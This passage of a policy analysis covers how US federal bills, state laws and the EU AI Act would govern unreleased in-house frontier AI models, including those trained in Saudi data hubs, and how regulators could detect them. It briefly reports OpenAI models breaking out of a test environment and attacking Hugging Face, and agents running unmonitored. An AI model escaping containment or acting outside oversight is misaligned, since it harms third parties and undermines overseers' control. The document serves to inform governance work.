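Either approach would cover more unreleased models than a rule that starts at release, but neither would bind a foreign company with no ties to the regulating state. If officials had to test a model before a company's staff could use it, they would see it while it was still in-house, but they might never see a model that the company stored without using. Duties based on a company's size would apply whatever it did with its models, but a small developer could escape them. Bills now before the US Congress use parts of both ideas.

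### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in when the evaluations happen and who does them.

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use. Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,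 2026). Their announcement also mentions emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so a company that kept its model in-house would not need one. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Such monitors could see unreleased models, but the licensing requirement alone would not place them inside companies.

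Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it is still in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte was not a formal co-sponsor of the revision. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The details below are from the July text, and some may have changed in the revision.

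| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for the biggest spenders (July text) |
| Trigger | Internal or external deployment | Release | Starting a training run; deployment for the transparency report (July text) |
| Who evaluates | Government staff inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
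| Training abroad and foreign companies | Not addressed in the sponsors' announcement | No rule reported | Covered if the developer operates in US interstate or foreign commerce, with a further condition on the model (July text) |
| Power to stop a model | Block release; emergency orders | Refuse approval | Suspend development, deployment or internal use (July text) |
| Start | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | No date reported | Frameworks and audits a year after enactment at the earliest (July text) |
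| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced | Original in committee; revision published in summary |

All three will have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027 unless the present one passes them first.

### FRONTIER's rules for in-house models

The July *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier developer much as California does, as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer's size determines how many duties it has. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.

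A very large developer is one that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which can see its unredacted records at any time (*Section-by-Section Summary*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

For in-house models, this goes further than the state laws in some respects. The framework must cover the decision to use a model internally at all, so nobody has to determine what counts as "extensive" use. Theft of the weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong.

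The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk only through this power, so they could not use an order like the one Anthropic received in June for that purpose.

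This power covers unreleased models, but the Secretary can use it only after learning of the danger. A verification organisation that finds an imminent risk must refer it within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to retain such an organisation. For other developers, the Secretary would depend mostly on their own reports, audits and whistleblowers.

The regulator also could not lower the compute threshold, only raise it. If algorithms keep improving as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, the regulator would need to lower the threshold to keep covering the same dangerous abilities.

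When a model is trained abroad, coverage depends on the developer's business rather than the location of its chips. An American company that sold AI at home and trained a model in Riyadh would clearly be an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". But the bill covers only models "made available or used" in that commerce. If the company kept the model in Riyadh and only its Saudi staff used it, it could argue that the bill didn't cover the model. A Saudi company with no American business would have a stronger argument. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER was already unclear on this point. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another LessWrong analysis, notes that nothing in that draft limited it to American developers and guesses that it might apply to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

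### SAFE's bounds on capability growth

SAFE would give the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a power that the other two bills would not. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources that go into developing them. It could also require companies to maintain a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

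These limits would apply to development, so a company could not avoid them by keeping its models in-house. CAISI might, for example, cap the number of chips that AI agents may use for experiments, or require an engineer to approve every change the agents make to the next model's training code. It could therefore regulate a model that designs its successor without having to decide whether that work was "essential" to a product, as the European Commission might have to.

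A limit on inputs is easier to check than a limit on capability growth, since chips are hard to hide, but capabilities could still grow as better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips. A limit on capability growth avoids this problem but needs a reliable measure of capability. METR's hardest software tasks were too easy to show the full ability of Claude Mythos 5. An official could hardly prove that a model had improved too fast if both it and its predecessor had passed every available test.

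The idea has support inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, a more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds to the statement and would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors.

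Hashim and colleagues say timing is SAFE's biggest problem. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 6^1.5, or about 15, over the 18 months, so an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP when the bill passes would take about 7 × 10^24 when most of the measures begin. Some delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards. But the government could ask for notice of training runs and internal deployments much sooner, since that requires little more than a form and someone to review it.

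### What the administration does now

CAISI began as a place for voluntary testing. In spring 2026, the White House was still telling Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Then, around the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

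The reviews may no longer be very voluntary. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies have a reason to cooperate, because they saw the government shut down two Anthropic models in June. But an informal practice can change without a vote, and a company can challenge it in court if it thinks the government has no power to require the reviews.

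A bill could leave the government with less power over releases than it has now. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

As described, this practice applies to releases. A company may volunteer an in-house model for review, but it needs the approval only if it plans to release the model.

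The White House has also set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. This could do more for in-house models, because the duty applies to a company whether or not it releases a model. Its value depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. Auditors who can inspect internal models, monitoring records and access permissions could find the kind of lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August, when agents ran unmonitored, but those who read only the safety reports on released models could not. Hashim and colleagues do not report that auditors must examine in-house models, or that companies face any penalty for missing the deadline.

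In September, a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate that voluntary measures would not be enough. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups argued that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

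### Objections to testing before internal use

The main practical objection to federal testing before internal use is delay, since engineers change in-house models constantly. If five companies each moved one new version into internal use every week, evaluators would have to run 260 tests a year, and researchers would have to wait for the results.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in a plan for federal tests before release. Under that plan, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its tests on time. Requiring tests before internal use would make it harder to decide whether to set a deadline. An understaffed agency would let models through untested if it had a deadline, but could hold up research for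 months if it didn't.

One answer is to test less often, for example only before *widespread* internal use, as METR recommends. A regulator could also require a test when a model gains an important permission, such as access to the code that trains its successor. One of SAFE's sponsors, Celeste Maloy, speaks of companies doing their homework before systems "go into wide use", which suggests she does not want every experimental version tested. Evaluators already working inside the company would also lose less time than outsiders who have to arrange access for each test. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

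The other objection is that testing exposes secrets. An evaluator might see the weights, the training methods and the model's raw reasoning, and could pass them to a competitor or have them stolen by a spy. A government office that held results from every leading laboratory would be an attractive target for spies. Officials might also be tempted to use what they found. If a test showed that an unreleased model could break widely used cryptography, an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the weakness secret.

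SAFE's design reduces part of this risk, because evaluators inside the company can run tests on its own machines, so the weights can stay on site. The July FRONTIER text provides for secure submission of reports and protection of trade secrets, and lets companies redact what they publish. METR has also shown that outsiders can examine the most capable internal models of four rival companies. But secrecy has drawbacks, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of automated research showed. For a government evaluator, the sensible compromise is probably full access with limited publication. Preventing misuse by the government itself would require separate limits on who may see the results and for what purpose.

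A test before internal deployment can also come too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after breaking out of a test environment, so the danger arose during the kind of testing that the rule would require. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, an original supporter of FRONTIER, responded by pushing for language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Rules on secure test environments and protection for the weights could apply from the first day of training. Protecting the weights matters most for a model that a company stores and never uses.

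### Regulating the company instead of the model

All of these difficulties come from having to choose a stage in a model's development or use at which the rules apply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose avoiding them by having frontier AI laws cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Whether a company is covered would depend on a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, and its duties would extend to all of its frontier AI work.

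Bank supervision is similar. Once a bank is large enough, its supervisor examines how it manages risk as a whole, without waiting for it to sell a particular product. An AI developer's supervisor could likewise ask how the company guards its weights, what permissions its agents have and who checks their work. It wouldn't have to decide when training ended, whether staff use was "extensive" or whether an updated version was a new model.

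A law that based duties on research spending would cover unreleased models, because a company has to pay for research before it has anything to release. Safe Superintelligence has no product, but *Congress moves at tech pace* puts its value at $32 billion. A revenue test, like those in the state laws, could miss such a company for years, while a spending test could cover it as soon as it had spent enough on chips and researchers.

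Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute also makes the proposal to base duties on research spending look better. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already argued that a single model's training compute is a poor guide to its risks. A duty based on research spending would cover Anthropic even if all its models used fewer than 10^26 operations each.

FRONTIER borrows only part of this. A company's spending counts only if it has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and its framework has to cover only models above that threshold. A developer that spent $20 billion on a series of very efficient models might therefore have no duties. The bill also requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing may not count as large. It might qualify through interest, since a start-up with $1 billion in bonds at 4% would earn $120 million over 36 months, but the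 bill's definitions leave unclear whether interest counts as revenue. Even so, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment welcomed the July version for the insight it would give into "labs-as-entities and their internal deployments" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They’re Saying*).

Some people in the executive branch are considering another company-based approach, a self-regulatory organisation, in which an industry body writes binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Lawfare published a proposal for such a body to bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. The usual objections are that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would stifle the industry. The proposal tries to address both through the body's governance and the agency's oversight. This approach is attractive for in-house models because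 developers would be members whether or not they had released anything.

### Small developers, spin-offs and state laboratories

The main weakness of a size test is that it can miss a small developer with a capable model. The European Commission cites an estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. The Gulf company's run, nine times as large, might cost a few hundred million, well below FRONTIER's $1 billion threshold. Salaries, failed experiments and data would add to that, but algorithmic progress makes the same model cheaper to train each year. A company that distils someone else's model could spend far less.

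Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that company-based rules should be the centre of the system, supported by other kinds of rule. That is reasonable, but regulators would again need a compute or capability test for developers below the spending threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these developers, but regulators would also have to supervise many companies that pose no unusual risk. A light duty to notify the regulator of a large training run seems to suit these companies better than full supervision.

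Spin-offs are a more familiar problem, and lawmakers usually deal with them by adding up the figures for companies under common control, as both FRONTIER and the state laws do. But the July definition of an affiliate needs fixing, because it refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

A common-control test does not cover a new company that is independent of the developer. Suppose a developer gives its weights and 50 researchers to a start-up in which it holds a small minority stake. The start-up now has a model that cost $2 billion to develop, but it has spent nothing on development itself. A statute could count the model's development cost as the recipient's own spending, much as SB 53 counts the original training run when a developer modifies someone else's model.

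State-backed laboratories may have no ordinary revenue, since their money can come from a government budget or a sovereign wealth fund. A spending test suits them better than a revenue test, but their accounts may be secret. American law also generally protects laboratories owned by foreign states from lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity that has a sufficient link to the United States. The regulating state may also regulate its own projects less strictly. The July FRONTIER text, for example, excludes risks from lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

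The hardest case is a company with no business in the regulating state. A size threshold gives a state no more authority over a foreign company than a compute threshold does. Even if Washington set the spending threshold at one dollar, it would have no practical way to supervise a Saudi developer with no American office, staff, customers or owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal addresses which developers a statute should cover, but it doesn't give a state jurisdiction over them. Either the state where the company is based or trains its models would have to adopt such a law, or another government would have to attach conditions to something the company wants, such as a licence for advanced chips.

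## Which duties would attach to an unreleased model trained in a data zone, and how would a regulator find out?

Suppose three developers train four models in Saudi hubs and release none of them. A large Californian company trains two, one of them with more than 10^26 operations, and a French company and a Gulf state's developer train one each. Under present law, AI safety duties would clearly apply only to the Californian company's larger model. The French company, whose Paris staff use its model, might have extensive duties under the EU AI Act, but only on disputed readings of the Act. The other two models would bring almost no duties. Even where a duty applies, the regulator would depend mostly on the company or its employees to learn that the model exists.

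### Territory, nationality and effects

A state usually bases its claim to regulate someone on territory, nationality or effects. Territory covers what happens on the state's soil, even if part of the conduct takes place elsewhere. Nationality covers the state's own citizens and companies when they act abroad. A company is generally a national of the state where it was incorporated, a rule the International Court of Justice applied in *Barcelona Traction* (1970).

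Effects are the most disputed basis for jurisdiction, because the state regulates conduct abroad for its consequences at home. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an American court applied US competition law to an agreement that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad, because they intended it to affect US imports and it did.

Even when a state may regulate conduct abroad, it cannot enforce its rules there without permission. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute a French officer over a collision on the high seas, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law allows it. California can therefore pass a law about a training run in Riyadh, but it cannot send an investigator there unless Saudi Arabia agrees.

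In a hub, Saudi Arabia gives up part of its territorial jurisdiction. Other states keep the jurisdiction they had, and each legislature decides how much of it to use. The EU, for example, could require every company incorporated in a member state to report large training runs anywhere in the world, but the AI Act does not do this.

### The four cases

The cases assume that Saudi Arabia has enacted the hub law as drafted and that training starts in 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws are in force. Each run uses 18,000 chips that sustain 10^15 operations a second.

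- Case A: a California company with revenue above $500 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its staff in San Francisco use it.
- Case B: the same company trains a smaller model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the same staff use it.
- Case C: a developer owned by a neighbouring Gulf state trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has no business in the United States or the EU.
- Case D: a French company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and its staff in Paris use it.

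The Gulf developer uses a private hub run by its own government. The other two companies rent chips in a virtual hub, where the law of the customer's home country governs the content.

### Case A: the large Californian run

SB 53 applies to the California company from the first day of the run because the company intends to train the model with more than 10^26 operations. At this speed, the run passes that figure after 64 days and ends after 129. The link to California is territorial because the company has its headquarters there and its staff use the model there.

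The company must publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights. It must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it must report critical safety incidents. It does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not deployed the model.

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require the company to list its models or disclose where it trained them. If the company sends its summaries 90 and 180 days after the run starts, nobody will be using the finished model when the first summary is sent. California might first learn of the model on day 180, about seven weeks after training ended, and only if the company had assessed the risk of using it.

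New York would also require registration and its own summaries if staff in New York used the model or helped build it. Illinois limits only its registration rule by territory, so its other duties formally apply too. The AI Act probably does not apply because nobody in the Union uses this model, though the company may sell others there.

SB 53 has no clause on conduct outside California, but that hardly matters when the people using the model are in San Francisco.

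### Case B: the smaller Californian run

The smaller model has a link to California but is below the state's compute threshold. It used six times the compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but it has no connection to the European Union. The smaller model is probably the more typical case, since Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations.

SB 53 still has some effect if the company has trained another model above the threshold, as the company in case A has. The company's framework and summaries then have to cover only its frontier models, but the whistleblower rules refer to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, however much compute was used to train it.

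An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents could therefore warn the Attorney General that the smaller model posed a catastrophic risk, and the company could not lawfully punish them for it. The California Legislature encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. If the company had never trained a model above the threshold, the whistleblower rules would not apply either.

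The model could still become a frontier model, because the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards its total. That would take a little over 4 × 10^25 more operations, or two thirds as many as the original run used.

### Case C: the Gulf state's developer

No binding AI safety law clearly covers the Gulf developer. SB 53 applies to the developer if read literally, but a California court would probably have no authority over a foreign state's company that does nothing in California.

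New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The New York State Senate's text also defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a ministry that trained a model itself could not be a frontier developer. It is unclear whether a government-owned company could be. The EU's AI Act would not apply either, because the developer has no customers or staff in the Union and sends no output there.

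That leaves the two Gulf states. Private hubs would have immunities for their staff, premises, communications, data and technology, according to Pinsent Masons, and would be governed by the law of the government that owns the developer. That government could impose safety duties, but it would be regulating its own project.

Saudi rules would add little even if they applied. According to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026), the July 2026 risk management framework offers government and private bodies a single method for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks. But the framework is only guidance. A Saudi developer could not use a virtual hub to choose another country's law, because the draft allows only the law of the customer's own domicile or place of incorporation. The developer would then be under ordinary Saudi law, which has no AI statute.

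The chips may be the only American connection. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts had expected the hub law to help the Kingdom obtain chips that American export controls blocked it from getting.

The United States claims authority over controlled goods even after they leave the country. Other governments have not always accepted such claims. In 1982, European governments protested when the United States tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Still, a buyer that wants more chips has a reason to accept a reporting condition in an export licence, though no licence with that condition is publicly known.

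### Case D: the French company

The AI Act is the law most likely to apply to the French company, because people in Paris use the model. By the argument from Recital 97, that use puts the system around the model into service and so places the model on the market. The company's nationality is irrelevant, since the Act makes no distinction between European and foreign providers.

The company could not rely on the exemption for purely internal processes in *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act. Under the last part of the recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to" the relevant obligations, which supports the condition in the European Commission's questions and answers. The law presumes that this model carries systemic risk because training it took 5 × 10^25 operations.

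If this reading is right, the company has the full set of duties. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, guard the weights and report serious incidents. It must also prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The company could argue that Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market, and that a recital cannot change this. It could also argue that the exclusions for research cover the Paris staff's work. If either argument succeeds, only the Act's lighter rules on systems would apply.

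The hub changes almost nothing in this case. In a virtual hub, the authorities of the customer's home state would have powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over customer content, according to Al Tamimi & Company (2025). But the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is an EU body, not a French authority. Unless an agreement with Saudi Arabia mentioned the Office, it might have to work through France.

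### If a subsidiary runs the training

If a Saudi subsidiary trains the model in case A, SB 53's duties fall on the subsidiary, and the parent can argue that it only uses the model. California's position is then weaker, because the company with the duties is in Riyadh.

In case D the same arrangement would probably strengthen the EU's position. The Act's definition of a provider, which Pistillo quotes in full, includes a company that has a general-purpose model developed and then places it on the market. The Paris parent can therefore still be the provider if it hires a subsidiary to do the work.

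The subsidiary also has to supply the model to its parent. Supply from one company to another fits the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" better than a company's own use does. A court might disregard a transfer within a corporate group, but the Commission would have an argument that it lacks when a single company trains and uses the model.

A subsidiary makes no difference in case B, where the model is still too small for California's SB 53 to cover. In case C, it would matter only if the Gulf developer set up the subsidiary in the United States. A Californian subsidiary that planned and started the run would be a frontier developer under that law.

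### If only the output reaches staff in the EU

Suppose the French company's Paris staff cannot log in to the model, and colleagues in Riyadh run it and send them code and research reports. The company is then no longer using the system in the Union in any obvious sense, so the argument based on Recital 97 probably fails, and without it the duties on the model do not apply.

The Act's rule on output used in the Union does not close this gap. It covers providers and deployers established or located in a third country. It would apply to a Saudi subsidiary of the French company, or to the California company if it sent its model's output to engineers in Dublin. A separate rule still covers the French company itself as a deployer established in the Union. But both rules concern AI systems, and neither triggers the duties on general-purpose models.

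The French company could therefore avoid most of the duties it might have by moving the people who prompt the model from Paris to Riyadh, even though the model, its risks and the company that benefits would stay the same. Moving them would not work if the model were essential to a service for Europeans, such as choosing the posts they see, because the Commission treats that kind of internal use as placing the model on the market.

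### If the company releases the model a year later

In case A, if the company releases the model in California, it must publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. In case B, a California release adds no duties under SB 53. But if the company also sells the smaller model in Europe, it goes from having no duties for that model to having all the EU's duties for models with systemic risk.

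The Gulf developer would be in the same position in Europe. Sales in California would give California's courts a connection to the developer that they otherwise lack.

In case D, releasing the model ends the argument about internal use, but only from that point on. Whether the French company should have notified the Commission a year earlier depends on what it intended at the time. If its internal plans show that it always meant to sell the model in the EU, the two-week period probably began before training did.

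| Case | Never released | Subsidiary trains the model | Only output reaches EU staff | Released a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: California company, 2 × 10^26 | SB 53. Trigger: starting the run. Link: headquarters and staff in California. Framework, summaries, incident reports | Duties fall on the subsidiary; the parent's are arguable | SB 53 as before; the AI Act covers the system only | Transparency report in California; full EU duties if sold there |
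| B: same company, 6 × 10^25 | No duties on the model; whistleblower protection if the company has a larger model | No change | The AI Act covers the system only | Nothing new under SB 53; full EU duties if sold there |
| C: Gulf state's developer, 3 × 10^26 | No binding AI safety duty that a foreign state could enforce | No change, unless the subsidiary is American | Does not arise without EU staff; if it hired some, the system only | Full EU duties if sold there; SB 53 becomes easier to enforce if sold in California |
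| D: French company, 5 × 10^25 | AI Act, arguably. Trigger: own use of a system containing the model. Link: use in Paris. Notification, evaluation, security, incident reports | Stronger case for EU duties | Duties on the model probably fall away | Full EU duties |

### A regulator that cannot ask

An authority normally works out whether a law covers a company, demands information from it, checks whether it complies and then enforces the law. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper argue that with an in-house model, the authority cannot complete the first step because the problem is circular. Whether the law covers the company depends on how much compute it used, what the model can do and who uses it. Only the company knows these things, and the authority can demand this information only from a company the law covers.

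In case D, suppose the AI Office hears a rumour and asks the French company about its latest training run. The company has never sold a model, so it replies that it is not a provider and does not have to answer. To prove otherwise, the Office would need to show that staff in Paris use the model, which is what it was trying to find out. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) warns that an inaccurate answer or a refusal can itself lead to a fine, but this applies only if the company is a provider.

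The problem is less severe for companies that regulators already know. The California company sells models, publishes a framework and presumably has lawyers who often deal with regulators. It must send summaries even if no one asks for them. But if it leaves a model out of its risk assessments, California has no obvious way to notice.

Regulators in other fields avoid this circular problem by requiring companies to ask for permission. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial plans before testing on people. A company has to identify itself to get permission, and operating without permission is itself a violation.

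Lawmakers could also let a regulator question people the AI law does not cover. The American tax authority can ask a court for a "John Doe" summons, which requires a business to hand over records about customers the authority cannot yet name. In 2016 it used one to look for users of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase who might owe tax. With a similar power, an AI regulator could require cloud companies to name customers that had rented more than 10,000 chips for over a month, without first proving that any of them was a frontier developer. Such a summons would work against an American cloud company with records in the United States, but not against a Saudi operator with no American business.

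### Ways of learning that a model exists

| Method | What the regulator learns | Use for a run in a Saudi hub |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | That a developer exists | Works if the developer has a presence in the regulating state |
| Advance notification | That a particular run is planned | Works for a home-based company, if the law requires it |
| Operator reports | Who rented many chips, and for how long | Needs Saudi law or a bilateral agreement |
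| Incident reports | That something has gone wrong | Works late, and only for developers under a reporting duty |
| Whistleblowers | Potentially anything | Best for companies with staff in California or the EU |
| Satellite and energy data | That a large data centre is running | Works from abroad, but does not identify the user or the model |

Registration works fairly well for models trained abroad because it depends on where the developer does business, not where its chips are. New York's office will publish a list of registered large developers, so a competitor or journalist could notice a missing name. A developer must renew its statement whenever ownership of the frontier model changes, which might draw attention to a transfer to a subsidiary. But the statement does not have to describe the models.

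Advance notification is better because the regulator learns about a particular run, possibly before it begins. The training location hardly matters, because the company has to plan the compute wherever it trains. None of the three American states requires this notice. The EU does, but only from a model's provider. That excludes the companies in cases A to C, and case D is disputed.

The EU AI Act's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* also lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk if it "becomes aware" of one that nobody has notified. This power helps once somebody has told the Commission about the model. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about such a model, but the scientists have no special access to a private training run in Riyadh.

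Operator reports would have to come through Saudi Arabia. The draft hub law provides a starting point because, according to O'Connell, the Saudi authority would keep a register of all hubs, with each hub's foreign states and agreements. For the Gulf developer's private hub, the entry would at least show that a foreign government had a data centre in the Kingdom. For a virtual hub, Saudi Arabia would approve the hub and the foreign state whose law applies, but not each customer, so the register might show that a provider hosts content under French law without showing that a French company had rented 18,000 chips. A guest country could ask for customer reports when it negotiates its agreement, which would be much easier than getting them after a training run.

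Incident reports reveal a model only after something has gone wrong, and a model in storage may never lead to a report. California's form must record whether an incident was associated with internal use, so a report could be the state's first sign of an in-house model. But a company can't report an incident until it discovers it, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own.

An employee can reveal what the company leaves out of its filings. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source on violations, but an insider must recognise the problem, know that it matters legally and be willing to risk their career. California's SB 53 helps in case A. The company must either tell the employees responsible for these risks about their rights every year or display a notice of those rights at work. It must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns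 and give monthly updates to the person who raised one.

That protection probably doesn't extend to a subsidiary's engineer in Riyadh, because American courts presume that employment laws apply only within the United States. In case D, the EU's whistleblower directive has, since August 2026, protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an online channel for such reports. New York's act has no similar rule. None of these laws would protect an employee of the Gulf developer, who might also face prosecution at home.

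Satellite images can reveal the building without anyone's permission. Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power from the cooling equipment. Computer Weekly described a plan for Saudi Arabia in which several hundred thousand chips would use 500 megawatts. If that means 300,000 chips, each needs about 1.7 kilowatts, and the 18,000 chips in these cases need about 30 megawatts. That is around 7% of Saudi Arabia's present data-centre capacity. A data centre that size would be hard to hide on its own, but on a 500-megawatt campus the developer would be one of several tenants.

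The power level also doesn't show how large the training run is. The Californian company's two runs both draw 30 megawatts, but the larger one lasts 129 days and the smaller one 39. An observer would have to know when a run started and stopped to tell whether it was above California's threshold. Electricity records would help, but the Saudi grid operator has them. The EU collects yearly energy figures from data centres of 500 kilowatts or more, but only on its own territory. The building would also look much the same from above if the chips were used to answer users' questions for those four months instead of to train a model.

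For the companies in cases A, B and D, the most promising method is to require them to notify their home authorities of a planned run, and to protect whistleblowers on their staff if they fail to do so. The home authority can enforce both measures without acting in Saudi Arabia. California would need new legislation to create the notification duty, with a threshold low enough to include the smaller run. The EU would need new legislation to make the duty apply whether or not the model is placed on the EU market.

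No authority in the Gulf developer's home country has an interest in telling anyone else about the model. Export records could show Washington that 18,000 American chips had gone to the hub, and satellite images could show that the site was in use. Together they would be a reason to ask the two governments what the chips were being used for. Foreign intelligence services might learn more, but they would not necessarily tell a safety regulator.
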